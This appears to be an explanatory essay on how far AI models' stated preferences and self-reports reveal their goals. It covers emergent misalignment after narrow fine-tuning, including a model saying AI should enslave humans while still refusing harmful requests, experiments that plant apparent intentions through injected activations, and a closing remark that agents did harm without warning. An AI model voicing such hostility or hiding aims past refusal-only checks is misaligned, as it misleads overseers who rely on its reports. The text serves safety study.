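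Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked more directly for an effect on quality. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or religions, or saving different animals. The choices were coherent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, describes preferences found in experiments of this kind. Models preferred saving elephants to saving cockroaches, as expected, but they also rated the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa much higher than those of western Europeans, which their developers presumably did not intend.

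Zhou and Ackerman then had the models produce competition entries: essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which didn't know about the outcomes, compared the two entries. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome, excluding ties.

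| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Plain exhortation to do well against no exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is close enough to an even split to be chance. The 76.8% shows that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognize them. If a model wanted its top-ranked outcomes, in the sense of being willing to work harder for them, promising it one should have improved its writing at least a little.

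Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that a coherent set of choices is poor evidence that a model will put effort into getting what it chose, but it doesn't show that models have no preferences. A good translator can strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The last row of the table weakens this comparison somewhat, because models did produce worse work when a harmful cause stood to benefit. But a translator might also do worse work for an arms smuggler and equally good work for all decent charities. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may come from that training more than from each model's own ranking.

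Together with the results on refusals, this suggests that a model's preferences affect what it picks, recommends and declines more than how hard it works. A chatbot's stated preferences are therefore worth taking seriously as a sign of bias in its advice, but checking whether it is secretly working towards an outcome requires other evidence.

### Hostile statements after narrow training

Sometimes a hostile statement reveals that something is wrong with a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training in one bad habit leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

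According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later experiments used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports to produce the same effect in several families of models. Unlike models that a user has tricked into dropping their rules, the affected models can still refuse direct requests for help with something harmful while giving hostile answers to open questions about power or society. Someone who tested only for refusals might conclude that such a model was safe.

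Researchers have looked inside models for the cause. In one experiment, they produced the effect with a very small addition to a model's parameters. The addition measures how strongly the model's internal activity matches one pattern, then adds a second, fixed pattern in proportion to the match. Such a simple change was enough, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to give hostile answers, and that the training made it more likely to use it.

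Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how narrow training changed models' internal activity. The changes on the training examples overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated test questions, which helps to explain how training on code could affect answers about society. They could also use a model's activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer worse afterward.

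Another study suggests how a model might switch between characters with opposite wishes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a pattern of internal activity that tracks which of two tasks a model will choose, even as its instructions change. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, the researchers identified this pattern while the model was acting as a helpful assistant. The same pattern also predicted the choices of an evil character with opposite preferences, and the researchers could change those choices by altering it. If so, a character's preferences help to determine what the model chooses while playing that character, and not only what it says.

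A model can still write "AI should enslave humans" without planning to enslave anyone. Its hostile answers don't cause its flawed code, but both come from the same training, so finding one is a reason to check for the other. A developer should examine a model that starts to make hostile statements after further training, especially if the earlier version never made them.

### Models' reports on their internal activity

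A model's statements about its wishes would be better evidence if it could observe its own internal activity. Conversation alone can't show whether it can, because models can imitate human descriptions of inner life. In experiments at Anthropic, Lindsey therefore changed a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports changed too (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

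He recorded the model's activity in response to a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern specific to that word. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted an answer as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the word, and then identified the word correctly. Otherwise the pattern might simply have made the model say "dust", and the model could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

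Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials with no injected thought, none of the publicly available models claimed to notice one. Even when a model failed to notice an injected pattern, the pattern could still affect its answer. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything, then remarked that the ocean was calm.

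These figures make a yes much more informative than a no. Suppose half of the trials contain an injected thought, as the model is told in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). If the model detects 20% of them and never raises a false alarm, a yes means a thought was certainly injected, but a no only reduces the probability from 50% to about 44%. If reports about goals were similar, a model's statement that it had no hidden aim would be almost worthless as evidence, even if the model was as honest as it could be.

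Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its internal activity as well as the text of the conversation. The experiment also shows that someone can plant an apparent intention that the model will report as its own.

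Lindsey emphasises that these abilities are unreliable, that the situation is unnatural, and that a model may invent much of the detail in its reports. For instance, when Opus 4.1 correctly named a word, it also described how the thought felt, which he could not check.

His results needn't conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's, because the two studies asked for different things. A person may notice that she has a headache without knowing how many she gets in a year. Similarly, a model can sometimes report a word that is active inside it. But Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activity at a given moment doesn't represent how often it gives in to pushback, because that depends on how it would respond across many conversations. Most of what people want to know about a machine's wishes also depends on more than one moment, including Hanson's question about what Sophia would do with humans.

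### The value of hostile and friendly statements

A machine's statement is evidence that it has a goal to the extent that machines with that goal are more likely to say it than machines without it. Developers train nearly all assistants to be friendly, so dangerous and harmless ones will usually make the same friendly statements. Hostile statements are rarer, so they can be more informative if nobody scripted or requested them.

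A hostile answer could be much stronger evidence about a model than a friendly one, as some invented figures show. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous tendency. When asked about harming people, 95% of the dangerous models and 99% of the others give a friendly answer, and the rest give a hostile one. After a friendly answer, the chance that a model is dangerous falls only slightly, from 1% to 0.96%. After a hostile answer, it rises to nearly 5%. That justifies an investigation, but about 19 out of 20 models that give a hostile answer would not be dangerous.

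How much a statement is worth also depends on the system that produced it.

| System | Hostile statement | Friendly statement | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted robot such as Sophia | Tells us about the writer, not the robot | Tells us about the writer, not the robot | Who wrote the line and what the software controls |
| Ordinary assistant | Worth checking if nothing in the conversation invited it | Very little | How it and similar models behave in tests |
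| Model playing a character | Little if it can only talk, but a warning if it can act | Little, since another character may behave differently | What it does while playing the part |
| Model after narrow training | A useful warning if the earlier version didn't make such statements | Little, since it may still refuse harmful requests | The same tests before and after the training |
| Agent with tools and a recorded plan | Serious if the statement changes when the plan does | Fair evidence of its next step, poor evidence of what it would do under pressure | Its plan and the record of its actions |

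Sophia's threat and its later declaration of love belong in the first row if writers supplied both. A companion robot that runs on a language model belongs in the second. If it tells its owner that it would never hurt her, it is probably right, because most such systems don't hurt people. But she could have guessed that before it spoke, and a model with a dangerous flaw would probably say the same thing.

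An agent's statement about its next step is the most useful kind of statement in the table, because someone can compare it with the plan and with what happens a minute later. A lack of hostile statements is much less reassuring, since in 2026 AI agents did real harm without first saying they wanted to.
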